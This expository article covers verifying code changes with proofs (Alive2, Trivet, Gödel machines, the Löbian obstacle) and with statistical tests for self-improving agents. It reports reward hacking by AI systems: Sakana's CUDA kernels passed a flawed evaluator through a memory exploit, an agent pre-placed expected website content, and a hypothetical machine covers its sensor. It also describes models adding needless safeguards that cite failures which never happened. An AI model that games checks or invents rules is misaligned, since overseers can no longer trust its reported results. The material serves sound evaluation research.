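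LLVM's developers widely use a validator called Alive2 to vet transformations before accepting them. Its standard is refinement, because the language leaves some behaviour undefined and optimisers exploit that freedom. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, give the definition as three rules, which apply to every input:

- If the old code does something completely undefined, such as dividing by zero, the new code may do anything.
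- If the old code returns "poison", which marks a result with no defined value, the new code may return anything but must not do something completely undefined.
- If the old code returns an ordinary value, the new code must return the same value.

For example, suppose a program tests whether *x* + 1 is greater than *x*, and the addition yields poison if it overflows. An optimiser may replace the test with "true". The addition overflows only when *x* = 2,147,483,647, and the second rule allows any answer for that input. Replacing "true" with the test breaks the third rule, because the new code would return poison for that input, where the old code returned "true".

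Alive2 sends the whole comparison to a solver, which can time out on long code or difficult arithmetic. Alive2 also works only for numbers of a fixed width, so a transformation that involves two widths between 1 and 64 bits, with the first smaller than the second, would need 2,016 separate checks.

Loops are harder still. Alive2 copies out the body of a loop a fixed number of times and does not check any further passes. An optimiser might replace the summing loop with the plain formula and a test that returns 0 for *n* below 1. A validator that checks only the first 100 passes could approve this replacement, although it goes wrong at *n* = 46,341.

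### Proofs written by language models

Proof assistants such as Lean can express theorems about every width and any number of passes, but people used to have to write most of the proofs. Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, has a language model write them instead. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each finished proof and rejects it if the model has made a mistake. The model then tries again, so nobody needs to trust the model.

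A program with no language model in it first writes the theorem that the new code refines the old, and an outline of the proof, divided into cases by where undefined behaviour can arise. Many of these cases follow directly from the rules of refinement, and Trivet completes them automatically. The language model proves the rest, for example by showing that two formulas always give the same value. At the same time, Trivet prompts the model for a counterexample, in case the transformation is wrong.

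Trivet accepts a refinement proof on four conditions:

1. The Lean kernel accepts it.
2. It contains no placeholder for a missing step.
3. It uses only Lean's standard axioms.
4. The model has not altered the two programs or the theorem.

Without the last two, a model could add a convenient axiom or prove an easier theorem.

Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 148 transformations. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones, leaving one undecided. On 30 loop-free transformations with fixed widths, Alive2 proved 20 and timed out on the other 10, all of which Trivet proved. Without the outlines, Trivet found 26 fewer proofs. On cases it could solve with or without them, the outlines cut the average cost by 88%. However, the transformations are short, and those with loops belong to a restricted class, so the results don't show that a language model could prove the correctness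 of an edit to a large program such as a web browser.

A new program can pass a refinement proof even if it is slower than the old one. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) therefore calls for two checks on its optimisations, which replace a few neighbouring instructions. Alive2 can prove correctness, but a separate tool has to estimate speed. A simple tool assumes a fixed time for each instruction, while a more accurate one, llvm-mca, simulates how a specific processor would run the code.

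### Hutter's procedure

A proof can also cover speed if it includes an upper limit on the running time. Marcus Hutter's procedure uses such proofs to speed up any well-defined computation. It starts with a correct but possibly slow program *p\** and an input *x*, and runs three routines in parallel.

- Routine A gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program *p* gives the same output as *p\** on every input and never takes longer than a time bound *t_p*. It puts each such program on a list, together with its bound.
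- Routine B also gets 10%. It computes the bounds for the input *x* and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Routine C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the best program so far for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4 steps and so on, each time using whichever program is then the best. As soon as one finishes, C returns its answer and everything stops.

Hutter proves that the total time is at most

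*5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p*

for every program *p* that has such a proof. Here *t_p*(*x*) is the bound on *p*'s running time, and *time_{t_p}*(*x*) is the time needed to compute that bound. The numbers *c_p* and *d_p* depend on *p* but not on *x*. The factor 5 comes from routine C. Restarting with a doubled limit can take up to four times *t_p*(*x*) steps, and because C gets only 80% of the time, four becomes five.

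For example, the standard way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ steps. Nobody knows whether any method takes only about *n*² log *n* steps. If one does, and it has the required proof, then Hutter's procedure is already at most about five times slower on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

But the matrices would have to be absurdly large, because *c_p* includes the time that routine A needs to reach the proof. There are fewer than 2^(*l*+1) proofs of up to *l* bits, and checking one takes time proportional to at most *l*². Hutter's estimate is

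*c_p = 40·2^(l+1)·O(l²)*

where *l* is the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, 40·2^1001 is about 8.6 × 10^302, and the last factor could multiply this by another million. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. And 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, which is very short for a proof that two programs are equivalent.

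Routine A is therefore unlikely to find anything helpful in time on any input that people could use. Routine C would just run *p\**, which takes at most five times as long as running *p\** directly.

Hutter's result is consistent with Blum's theorem that some functions have no fastest program. For such a function, some program is exponentially faster than Hutter's procedure on all but finitely many inputs, but that program can't be proved equivalent to *p\**. If it could, routine A would eventually find the proof, and the procedure would be slower than that program only by a constant factor and a constant delay.

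### The Gödel machine

Hutter's procedure never improves routine A, so it never gets better at finding proofs. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an improver that could get better at this. A Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with a solver and a searcher. The solver does the machine's ordinary work, such as controlling a robot. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's software, together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

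A rewrite may change the solver, the searcher or the way they share computing time. It may also replace the axioms or the utility function, as long as the change is better according to the old utility function. The only parts of memory it cannot change are those that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

To reason about all this, the searcher needs axioms that describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory, and what it costs
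- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs
- the machine's initial software, including the searcher
- the utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life
- ordinary arithmetic and probability.

Before switching to a new program at time *t*, the machine must prove a theorem of the form

*u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)*

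The right-hand side has to include the possibility that, if the machine doesn't switch, the searcher may find something better later. Suppose the machine has 900,000 steps left and its solver earns 0.1 points per step. The searcher finds a rewrite that would earn 0.2 points per step but delete the searcher. Switching is worth 180,000 points, and keeping the present solver for good is worth 90,000. If the searcher would find a solver that earns 0.5 points per step after another 100,000 steps, though, waiting is worth 10,000 + 400,000 = 410,000 points, so the theorem is false and the machine should not switch. A rewrite that made the same improvement but kept the searcher would be worth 420,000 points, if it didn't delay the later discovery.

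Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite a Gödel machine makes is "globally optimal", but only in the sense that, given the machine's resources and its current searcher, switching now is better than waiting for whatever the searcher would otherwise find. A machine that never finds a proof keeps its original solver, however bad it is, and this doesn't contradict the theorem.

The claim also assumes that someone can write the utility function as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms would let the machine prove every rewrite useful. The axioms about the hardware and the environment must also be true. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about how long an instruction takes, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

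Schmidhuber's searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and a program's share of the time falls exponentially with its length. If the shortest suitable program is 1,000 bits long, it gets about one part in 2^1000 of the time. Hutter's procedure has the same difficulty. Schmidhuber points out that a short program can write a long proof, and that a Gödel machine, unlike Hutter's procedure, can speed up its own searcher. But the original searcher still has to find the first rewrite.

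### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on an implementation of the Gödel machine. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) presented designs, and Steunebrink described the state of the project in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

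By then he had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own instructions and memory. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program had about 50 million chances per second to do so. He considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a description of how Sleight operates that the searcher could use in its proofs. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that contained the prover itself.

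So the project had produced an environment for running a Gödel machine, but the interview doesn't mention any rewrite that a machine had proved useful and then carried out. Most recent self-improving systems don't attempt proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems, including several named after the Gödel machine, have replaced proofs with tests and statistical estimates.

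### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink mentioned another possible difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described earlier in 2013. It concerns any machine that must approve a successor that reasons the same way, and it would remain even if the machine could find proofs instantly.

1. The machine acts only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe.
2. The successor will follow the same rule and use the same system.
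3. The machine can't work out in advance everything the successor will do.
4. It therefore needs a general argument: the successor acts only on proofs in *T*, whatever *T* proves is true, and so the successor's actions will be safe.
5. For this argument, *T* must prove statements of the form "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
6. *T* can prove such a statement only if it can already prove that the action is safe.

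The third premise is reasonable because the machine would have little reason to build a successor that it could predict in every detail. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, treats reasoning about smarter successors as a separate problem.

The last premise is Löb's theorem, after the logician Martin Löb. If □φ means "*T* proves φ", the theorem states:

*If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

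Löb's theorem applies to any system *T* that includes basic arithmetic. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates it with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If *T* could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if *T* proves it, then *T* could also prove the hypothesis, even if it were false.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement that refers to itself, much as Rogers's theorem uses a program that refers to its own number. Assume that *T* proves □φ → φ.

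1. Construct a statement ψ that is equivalent, provably in *T*, to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".
2. Suppose *T* proves ψ. Since a computer can check a proof, *T* also proves that it proves ψ. From these two facts and the meaning of ψ, *T* proves φ.
3. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with the assumption, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is just what ψ means, so *T* has now proved ψ.
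5. *T* therefore also proves □ψ, and with step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent *T* can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't automatically help, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* establishes a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

How much this matters for a Gödel machine is less clear. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found that in one model based on formal logic, a simple version of the machine could not justify even obviously safe rewrites. Schmidhuber, however, expected some rewrites to be easy to justify, such as one that doubles the speed of part of the searcher.

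He may be right if the machine can show that the faster version will make exactly the same choices, because then it doesn't need a general argument that *T* is trustworthy. But a faster searcher will often find proofs the old one would not have found in time, and act on them. To approve the change, the machine must show that those extra actions will also be good, and this brings back the obstacle.

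### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is for each successor to use a weaker system. If we add to *T* the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, the stronger system can approve a successor that uses *T*. A machine that starts with a hundred such axioms, each about the system before it, can approve a hundred successors in a row. But each successor can prove less than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor by this method.

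Letting a machine trust successors that are as strong as itself can cause the opposite problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the machine has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. It could press it now or build a successor that will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button eventually. If the machine trusts such proofs, leaving the job to the successor seems fine. The successor reasons in the same way, as does every machine after it, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares found that some approaches to self-trust allow this kind of reasoning.

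*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes restricting the successor, which could look for proofs but leave every action to the original machine. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean placing part of its code off limits. Trivet has a similar arrangement, because its developers could replace the language model with a much better one while keeping the same Lean kernel. However, the machine can't improve the protected part, and its users need some other reason to trust that part.

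Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem holds only in systems that meet certain conditions, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines which logics of knowledge and belief meet them. For example, step 2 of the proof above fails without the principle that if *T* proves something, it also proves that it does so. But a machine that gives up this principle loses a natural way of reasoning about its own proofs.

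Finally, a machine could rely on probabilities instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would keep their properties while tiling, which LessWrong's *Tiling agents* defines as an agent repeatedly creating similar or slightly better versions of itself. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent gives up certainty, and a small chance of error in each rewrite can add up. If every rewrite independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of a thousand is harmful is about 63%.

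The obstacle arises when an improver tries to replace its own acceptance rule, or to approve a successor whose choices it can't predict. It doesn't affect a compiler that checks its output with Alive2, because each check compares two particular programs and the compiler never has to approve a new checker.

### The specification and the model of the machine

A proof that new code refines old code doesn't show that the old code was right. If a user wanted the sum formula to return 3 for *n* = −3, a validator would still reject a formula that did so, because the loop returns 0. STOKE's comparison also needs a list of the registers and memory locations that later code will read. If the list omits one, the validator can accept a sequence that puts the wrong value there.

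The proof is also about a mathematical model of the programming language, not about the compiler or the processor. Trivet's model leaves out "undef", a deprecated kind of undefined value in LLVM, so its proofs don't cover code that uses it. If the model described an instruction wrongly, Lean would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be about a slightly different language. Estimates of speed can also fail to match the real processor. STOKE's estimates generally matched measured running times, but differed substantially for some code that the processor could execute largely in parallel.

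Real hardware also makes errors. Schmidhuber acknowledges this and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should prove only that its statements are true with a certain probability. Such a machine would still need correct axioms about how often its hardware fails.

The utility function may be the hardest part to get right. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever a certain input is 11. Suppose the input comes from a sensor meant to detect a completed parcel delivery. If covering the sensor also produces a reading of 11, the machine may be able to prove that rewriting itself to cover the sensor is better than rewriting itself to deliver parcels. The proof would be correct, because the axiom rewards the reading, not the delivery. Hutter describes his own procedure as no help at all for poorly specified problems.

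## Accepting changes on tests and scores

Most improvers have no proof that a new program is better, so they run the old and new programs on a set of tasks and accept the new one if it scores higher. A higher score can be misleading. The new program may have been lucky, or the improver may have picked the luckiest of many candidates. The program may suit the tasks it was scored on but not others like them. The code that calculates the score may also be faulty.

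### Noise

Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of all tasks of some kind, and we estimate that rate by testing it on 100 of them drawn at random. If the true success rate is *p*, the score on *n* independent tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which here is 5 percentage points. If we score a new version on another 100 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 points, because both scores contain errors. A new version whose true success rate is 2 points lower would then score higher than the old one about 36% of the time.

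To detect a rise from 50% to 52% reliably, we need far more tasks. By the usual convention, a test should report a difference at most 5% of the time if there is none, so the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The test should also have 80% power, meaning that it detects a real rise 80% of the time. For that, the true rise must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The number of tasks for each version is therefore

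*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800*

Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take only about 385 tasks per version. With 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, the smallest rise that meets this standard is about 9 points.

Repeating the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in a score less than adding new ones. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 89 command-line tasks, and it succeeded in 387 of the 445 trials, or 87.0%. They give a standard error of about 1.7 points, which treats the trials as independent. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If all five attempts at each task always had the same result, there would be only 89 independent results, and the standard error for predicting performance on new tasks would be 3.6 points.

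After an audit, they disallowed one success, which lowered the score to 86.7%, and described this as roughly two standard errors above the best rival's 83.8%. But the rival's score has a similar standard error. If the two scores are independent, the lead is only about 1.2 standard errors of the difference, and two equally good agents would show a gap that large more than one time in five.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often an improver accepts bad changes when it keeps any change that raises the score. Their improver edited an agent's scaffold over 30 rounds, scoring one candidate per round on up to 40 tasks. On average across three benchmarks and two language models, 46% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on 300 held-out tasks. The held-out scores are noisy too, so some of those changes may have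 helped, and some of the other accepted changes may not have.

### The best of many candidates

An improver that returns the highest-scoring of several candidates adds an upward bias to the noise in the scores. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true success rate of 60%, and the improver scores each on a different set of 60 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6.3 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 72%. The improver appears to have gained 12 points, although no candidate is better than any other. With 100 candidates, the apparent gain is about 16 points. With 20 candidates and 600 tasks each, it is just under 4 points.

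All the candidates usually run on the same 60 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others for every candidate, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, and a candidate is less likely to score far above the rest by luck. If the results of every pair of candidates on the same task have correlation *ρ*, the expected false gain is multiplied by √(1−*ρ*).

| Correlation between candidates | Expected false gain of the best of 20 |
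|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 points |
| 0.5 | 8.4 points |
| 0.9 | 3.7 points |
| 1 | 0 |

High correlations between the candidates' scores are plausible when the candidates are small edits of one program. But an easy set of tasks still raises all 20 scores at once, so the old program has to run on the same tasks. Otherwise, the improver may accept a change that scored higher only because the tasks were easy.

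In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three new versions of an image classifier from the same starting version. They picked the one with the best score on 13,769 images, where it beat the starting version by 0.43 points. They then compared the two on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The gain disappeared: only the new version was right in 401 draws, and only the starting version in 405.

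### Overfitting and Lemma 1

An improver can also learn too much from its tasks. In the extreme case, the new program contains a list of their answers and is useless on any other task. Lemma 1 in the appendix of Zelikman and colleagues limits how far a program's average score on *n* independent tasks, *û*(*I*), can be from its expected score on new ones, *ū*(*I*). Scores run from 0 to 1. Programs have at most *l* characters from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, where both numbers are at least 2. The lemma states:

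*With probability at least 1 − δ, every such program I satisfies |û(I) − ū(I)| < ε, where ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n).*

Because this covers every program at once, it still holds for a program the improver chose after seeing the scores. If *ε* is small, the highest-scoring program is nearly the best. Its score may be up to *ε* too high and a rival's up to *ε* too low, so its expected score is at most 2*ε* below the rival's.

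The proof first considers a single program and then adds up the risk over all of them.

1. Fix one program before drawing the tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average score is off by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2*ε*²*n*).
2. By the definition of *ε*, *ε*²*n* = *l* ln|Σ| + ln(1/*δ*). The limit in step 1 is therefore 2*δ*²/|Σ|^(2*l*).
3. There are fewer than |Σ|^(*l*+1) texts of at most *l* characters.
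4. The chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. So the chance that any program's score is off by *ε* or more is at most |Σ|^(*l*+1) × 2*δ*²/|Σ|^(2*l*) = 2*δ*²/|Σ|^(*l*−1).
5. Since |Σ| and *l* are at least 2, |Σ|^(*l*−1) is also at least 2. The chance is therefore at most *δ*², which is no more than *δ*.

For programs of up to 2,000 characters over 100 symbols, *l* ln|Σ| is about 9,210. At 95% confidence, ln(1/*δ*) adds only 3. The lemma therefore requires 9,213/0.01, or about 920,000, tasks to guarantee an error below 0.1. With 100 tasks, it guarantees only an error below 9.6, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

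The number of tasks required is this large almost entirely because there are about 10^4000 possible programs. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with only 185 tasks for a single program fixed in advance, and with 335 tasks for 20 such programs.

The lemma gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be much smaller, so an improver with fewer than 920,000 tasks will not necessarily overfit. The limit has to hold for every program, including those that memorise answers. A text of 2,000 characters can hold about 13,000 bits, enough in principle for the answers to 13,000 yes-or-no tasks. But an improver that never sees the answers is very unlikely to write a program that memorises them. In STOP, the description of the meta-utility leaves out the individual tasks, so the improver learns about them only through scores.

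The figure of 335 can't be relied on either once the improver runs for several rounds, because the scores from each round influence which programs it writes next. The true risk depends on how much the improver learns about the tasks, which neither calculation measures. Running the finished program on new tasks is the direct way to find out, as Smith and colleagues did with GenProg's patches.

### Faulty evaluators

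Testing on more tasks doesn't help if the scoring code is wrong. In one of STOP's tasks, a program had to predict labels of 0 or 1, and its accuracy was the number of matches divided by the number of labels. Zelikman and colleagues found that some programs returned their predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the reported accuracy exceeded 1000%. NumPy, the numerical library used here, can compare a column of 30 numbers with a row of 30 by checking every pair. That makes 900 comparisons, of which perhaps 450 match, and dividing 450 by the 30 labels gives an accuracy of 1500%.

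An accuracy above 100% is obviously wrong, but other faults produce believable scores. When STOP's limits on the use of the language model were not strictly enforced, programs that ignored them did better, so the improver selected those programs. Razzhigaev and colleagues struck out one success on a task to build a pipeline that publishes files from a code repository on a website. The agent had put the expected content on the site in advance without completing the pipeline, and the checker accepted it.

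The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels, which are routines that run on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming these processors. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

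Outside users quickly reran some of the published kernels. One found that a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was three times slower than PyTorch. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out a mistake in the kernel's code. He also noted that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have made the company stop and check.

The outside users traced the false result to the way the evaluator used memory. The evaluator ran the original routine first, and its correct output stayed in memory after the program released the space. The faulty kernel then received the same space for its own output and left most of it unchanged, so the evaluator's check found the correct answer from the earlier run. The kernel also looked extremely fast because it skipped most of the work.

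Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way to "cheat". It said that a memory exploit in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the system had also exploited weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of these loopholes, and promised to revise its paper.

This exploit could arise without anyone planning it. A language model that writes thousands of kernels will make many mistakes, and the search keeps the kernels that score highest. If even one kernel in a thousand gets an enormous score because of a flaw in the evaluator, a search through several thousand will probably find such a kernel and select it. A more thorough search therefore makes a faulty evaluator more dangerous.

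### Fixes for failures that never happened

Even an accurate score may not show that a change is pointless. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied improvers that add components to the scaffold of an agent that plays a simple board game. A language model read the records of twelve games, with every move marked legal or illegal, and chose from four components. One repaired badly written moves, one blocked moves off the board, one only added notes, and one blocked violations of a "special rule". The last was for illegal castling, which occurred only when the researchers inserted it.

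The score was the share of games without a failure after the chosen components were added. If every move was already legal, the score was perfect without any components, so the right choice was to add none.

| Games shown to the model | Runs that added the special-rule component |
|---|---|
| An illegal special move inserted | 60 of 60 |
| All legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All legal, with some repeated squares | 15 of 60 |

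The game had no rule against repeating a square, but real board games do have rules about repetition. In the 15 runs, the models justified the component by citing violations that had never happened. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of these runs, and two of the five models never did this.

Cases occurred only when the instructions told the model that the games had failed, the model was not told that the list of rules was complete, and the pattern resembled a familiar rule. Changing the instructions or telling the model that the list was complete reduced the count to 0 of 60. Patterns that resembled no rule, such as moves to the corners, produced no cases in 180 runs.

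Wang and colleagues then let the models add components over four rounds and compared three acceptance rules.

- Accept a change unless the score falls. By the fourth round, 11 of 60 runs had the useless component.
- Accept a change only if the score rises. On games with some real failures, 2 of 60 runs had it, because the model had proposed it together with useful fixes.
- Accept a component only if the model cites a real failure that the component removes. No run had it, and all 60 still adopted the useful fixes.

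The last rule requires a reliable way to check that the cited failure happened, which is easy in a small game but often hard in a large program. The component didn't harm play, although unnecessary code still takes time to run and maintain. The experiment also made every accepted component permanent, so it doesn't show that an improver free to delete code would keep this component. When the researchers asked the models to look again without new information, the models removed the component 88% of the time.

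### Fresh tasks and paired comparisons

The simplest remedy for selection and overfitting is to score the chosen program again on tasks that were not used to write or choose it. On new tasks, the best of the 20 equal candidates would average 60% again, not 72%. But a task can't be reused for this check once its result has influenced a later change. An improver that used 500 new tasks in each of 30 rounds would need 15,000 tasks, and the original SWE-bench has only 2,294.

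Zhou and colleagues recommend running the updated agent and a frozen copy of the old one under matched conditions, because extra attempts or computing time can look like improvement. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks in one attempt would solve 75% in two independent attempts if a reliable test could pick out the correct answer.

If both versions run on the same tasks, we can also compare their results task by task. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help us tell which is better. Suppose 6% of all tasks are solved only by the new version and 4% only by the old one. Detecting this 2-point rise takes about 2,000 tasks per version instead of 9,800. The only extra requirement is to record each task's result as well as the total. The advantage disappears if the versions' results are unrelated, because they then differ on about half of all tasks.

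Razzhigaev and colleagues used a paired test to compare their agent with OpenAI's Codex. They first removed every task on which either agent had accessed the reference solution, for example through a web search, which left 655 tasks. Their agent solved 58.2% of these and Codex 59.4%. Two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about 40% of the time, and the researchers call the result parity. But the figures imply a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test doesn't establish that the agents are equally good. Codex could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points better to 1.6 points worse.

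### Sequential tests

An ordinary significance test is more likely to show a false gain if you check the results as they come in and stop once the new version is clearly ahead, because each check adds another chance of error. If the versions are equally good, checking at the 5% level after each tenth of the tasks leads to a false acceptance about 19% of the time.

A sequential test allows repeated checks, and one kind works like a bet on the new version. The improver starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of its money on each task. The money grows by a factor of 1.5 if only the new version succeeds, halves if only the old one succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. When the new version is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The improver can therefore check after every task and accept the change as soon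 as the money reaches 20 units.

Eight wins without a loss are enough to accept a change, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. Large improvements can therefore pass quickly, but small ones may need more tasks than a test with a fixed number of tasks would use.

The test can also miss real improvements if it bets too much on each comparison. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, every comparison was a win or a loss, and the test always bet 20% of the money. A version that wins 55% of the time is a real improvement, but with bets this large the money typically shrinks slightly, because the losses outweigh the slightly more frequent wins. With up to 512 comparisons, the test accepted such a version only 29% of the time. One remedy is to divide the money among several bet sizes at the start and add up the results.

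### Error budgets across many changes

A 5% risk of error may be acceptable for one change but not for a hundred. If an improver tests 100 useless changes at the 5% level, it will accept five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%.

Wu and colleagues give an improver a fixed error budget *δ* across all its tests. The *k*th test may have a false-acceptance chance of at most *δ*/(*k*(*k*+1)). These shares add up to at most *δ* however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the expected score is at most *δ*. The argument is the same as in step 4 of Lemma 1. A test uses up its share even if the change is rejected.

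They also give a number of tasks that is always enough for a simple paired test. The table uses their formula with *δ* = 5% and 80% power.

| Change tested | Allowed chance of false acceptance | Tasks for a 2-point gain | Tasks for a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 50,900 | 2,030 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 81,700 | 3,270 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 113,500 | 4,540 |

The numbers are high because the formula uses the worst case for how much the paired results vary. The hundredth change needs little more than twice as many tasks as the first, but a gain one fifth as large needs 25 times as many, so the number of tasks depends mainly on how small the improvements are.

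Wu and colleagues call their method a statistical Gödel machine because a statistical test takes the place of the proof. The test's guarantee is weaker than a proof's because it covers only the chosen score, allows a small chance of error, and doesn't compare a change with what the improver might find if it kept searching. It also assumes that the improver can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

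In one experiment, an improver adjusted a program that calculates areas under curves. When it accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. When it used further tests and an overall error budget, no run accepted such a change, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. This took about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. Testing each change at the 5% level without an overall budget did just as well and used slightly fewer evaluations, so the benefit came from the further tests.

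In other simulations the budget reduced false acceptances from 3–4% of runs to about 0.2%. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and the improver also rejected more of the useful changes and ended with a lower score.

A strict budget can stop improvement altogether. Gao and colleagues tried two versions of this method with at most 40 tasks per change. One accepted no changes, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Under the usual formula with their settings, a change has to beat the old program by about 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the thirtieth.

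Their own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are harmful, rather than the chance of accepting even one. It ignores small losses and corrects for the repeated use of tasks. Only 2.8% of the changes it accepted failed to improve the held-out score, compared with 46% for the rule that accepts any higher score. However, its average final gain was only slightly larger, at 24.8 points against 23.6 for the simpler rule, which finished ahead in two of the six settings. The researchers had planted weaknesses in the starting scaffold, and fixing those probably brought gains large enough to outweigh many small mistakes.

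TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than the 2.8% suggests. With the settings Gao and colleagues used, it ensures only that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes lose 10 points or more. Ten changes that each lost 5 points would not count against that limit, although together they would lower the score by 50 points. The guarantee also depends on an assumed size for the bias from reusing tasks, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating that size from data.

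### Independent timing of speed claims

A claimed speedup needs a separate check of the output and the running time. The tester can run the new program in a fresh process before running the old one, and fill the output buffer with wrong values beforehand, so that the new program can't pass by returning answers left in memory. New inputs make stored answers useless. On a graphics processor, the timer must wait for the work to finish, because the command that starts a kernel can return while the kernel is still running. Alternating runs of the old and new programs keeps a warm or busy machine from skewing the comparison.

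These checks require the published code and suitable hardware, which can be expensive, but they need far fewer runs than detecting a 2-point rise in success rate. Rerunning one kernel from the AI CUDA Engineer was enough to show that a claimed speedup of about 150 times was false.

Arithmetic can expose some errors without a rerun. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the standard way takes about 137 billion operations. A processor that can do at most 60 trillion operations per second needs at least 2.3 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.1 milliseconds, either the measurement is wrong or the kernel has skipped most of the operations. Skipping operations can be legitimate if most of the entries are zeros, so the tester still has to check the output.

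## Applying an improver to itself

We can use proofs and tests to evaluate changes to any program, including the improver's own code. But people use "self-improvement" to mean three different procedures. In the table, *I*₀ is the original improver and *s*₀ is some other program, such as a web browser.

| Procedure | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed improver | *s*₁ = *I*₀(*s*₀), *s*₂ = *I*₀(*s*₁), ... | only the browser |
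| Applying an improver once to its own code | *I*₁ = *I*₀(*I*₀) | the improver, once |
| Using each improved improver to make the next | *I*₁ = *I*₀(*I*₀), *I*₂ = *I*₁(*I*₁), ... | the improver, in every round |

Yampolskiy classifies self-improving software by its results instead. His three categories are modification, which changes code without making it better, weak self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement. Weak self-improvement makes a program better at its job, usually by tuning the same algorithm, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement requires each version to be better than the last at making further improvements. Buying more memory doesn't count, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself, but designing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 he knew of no working program that improved itself recursively.

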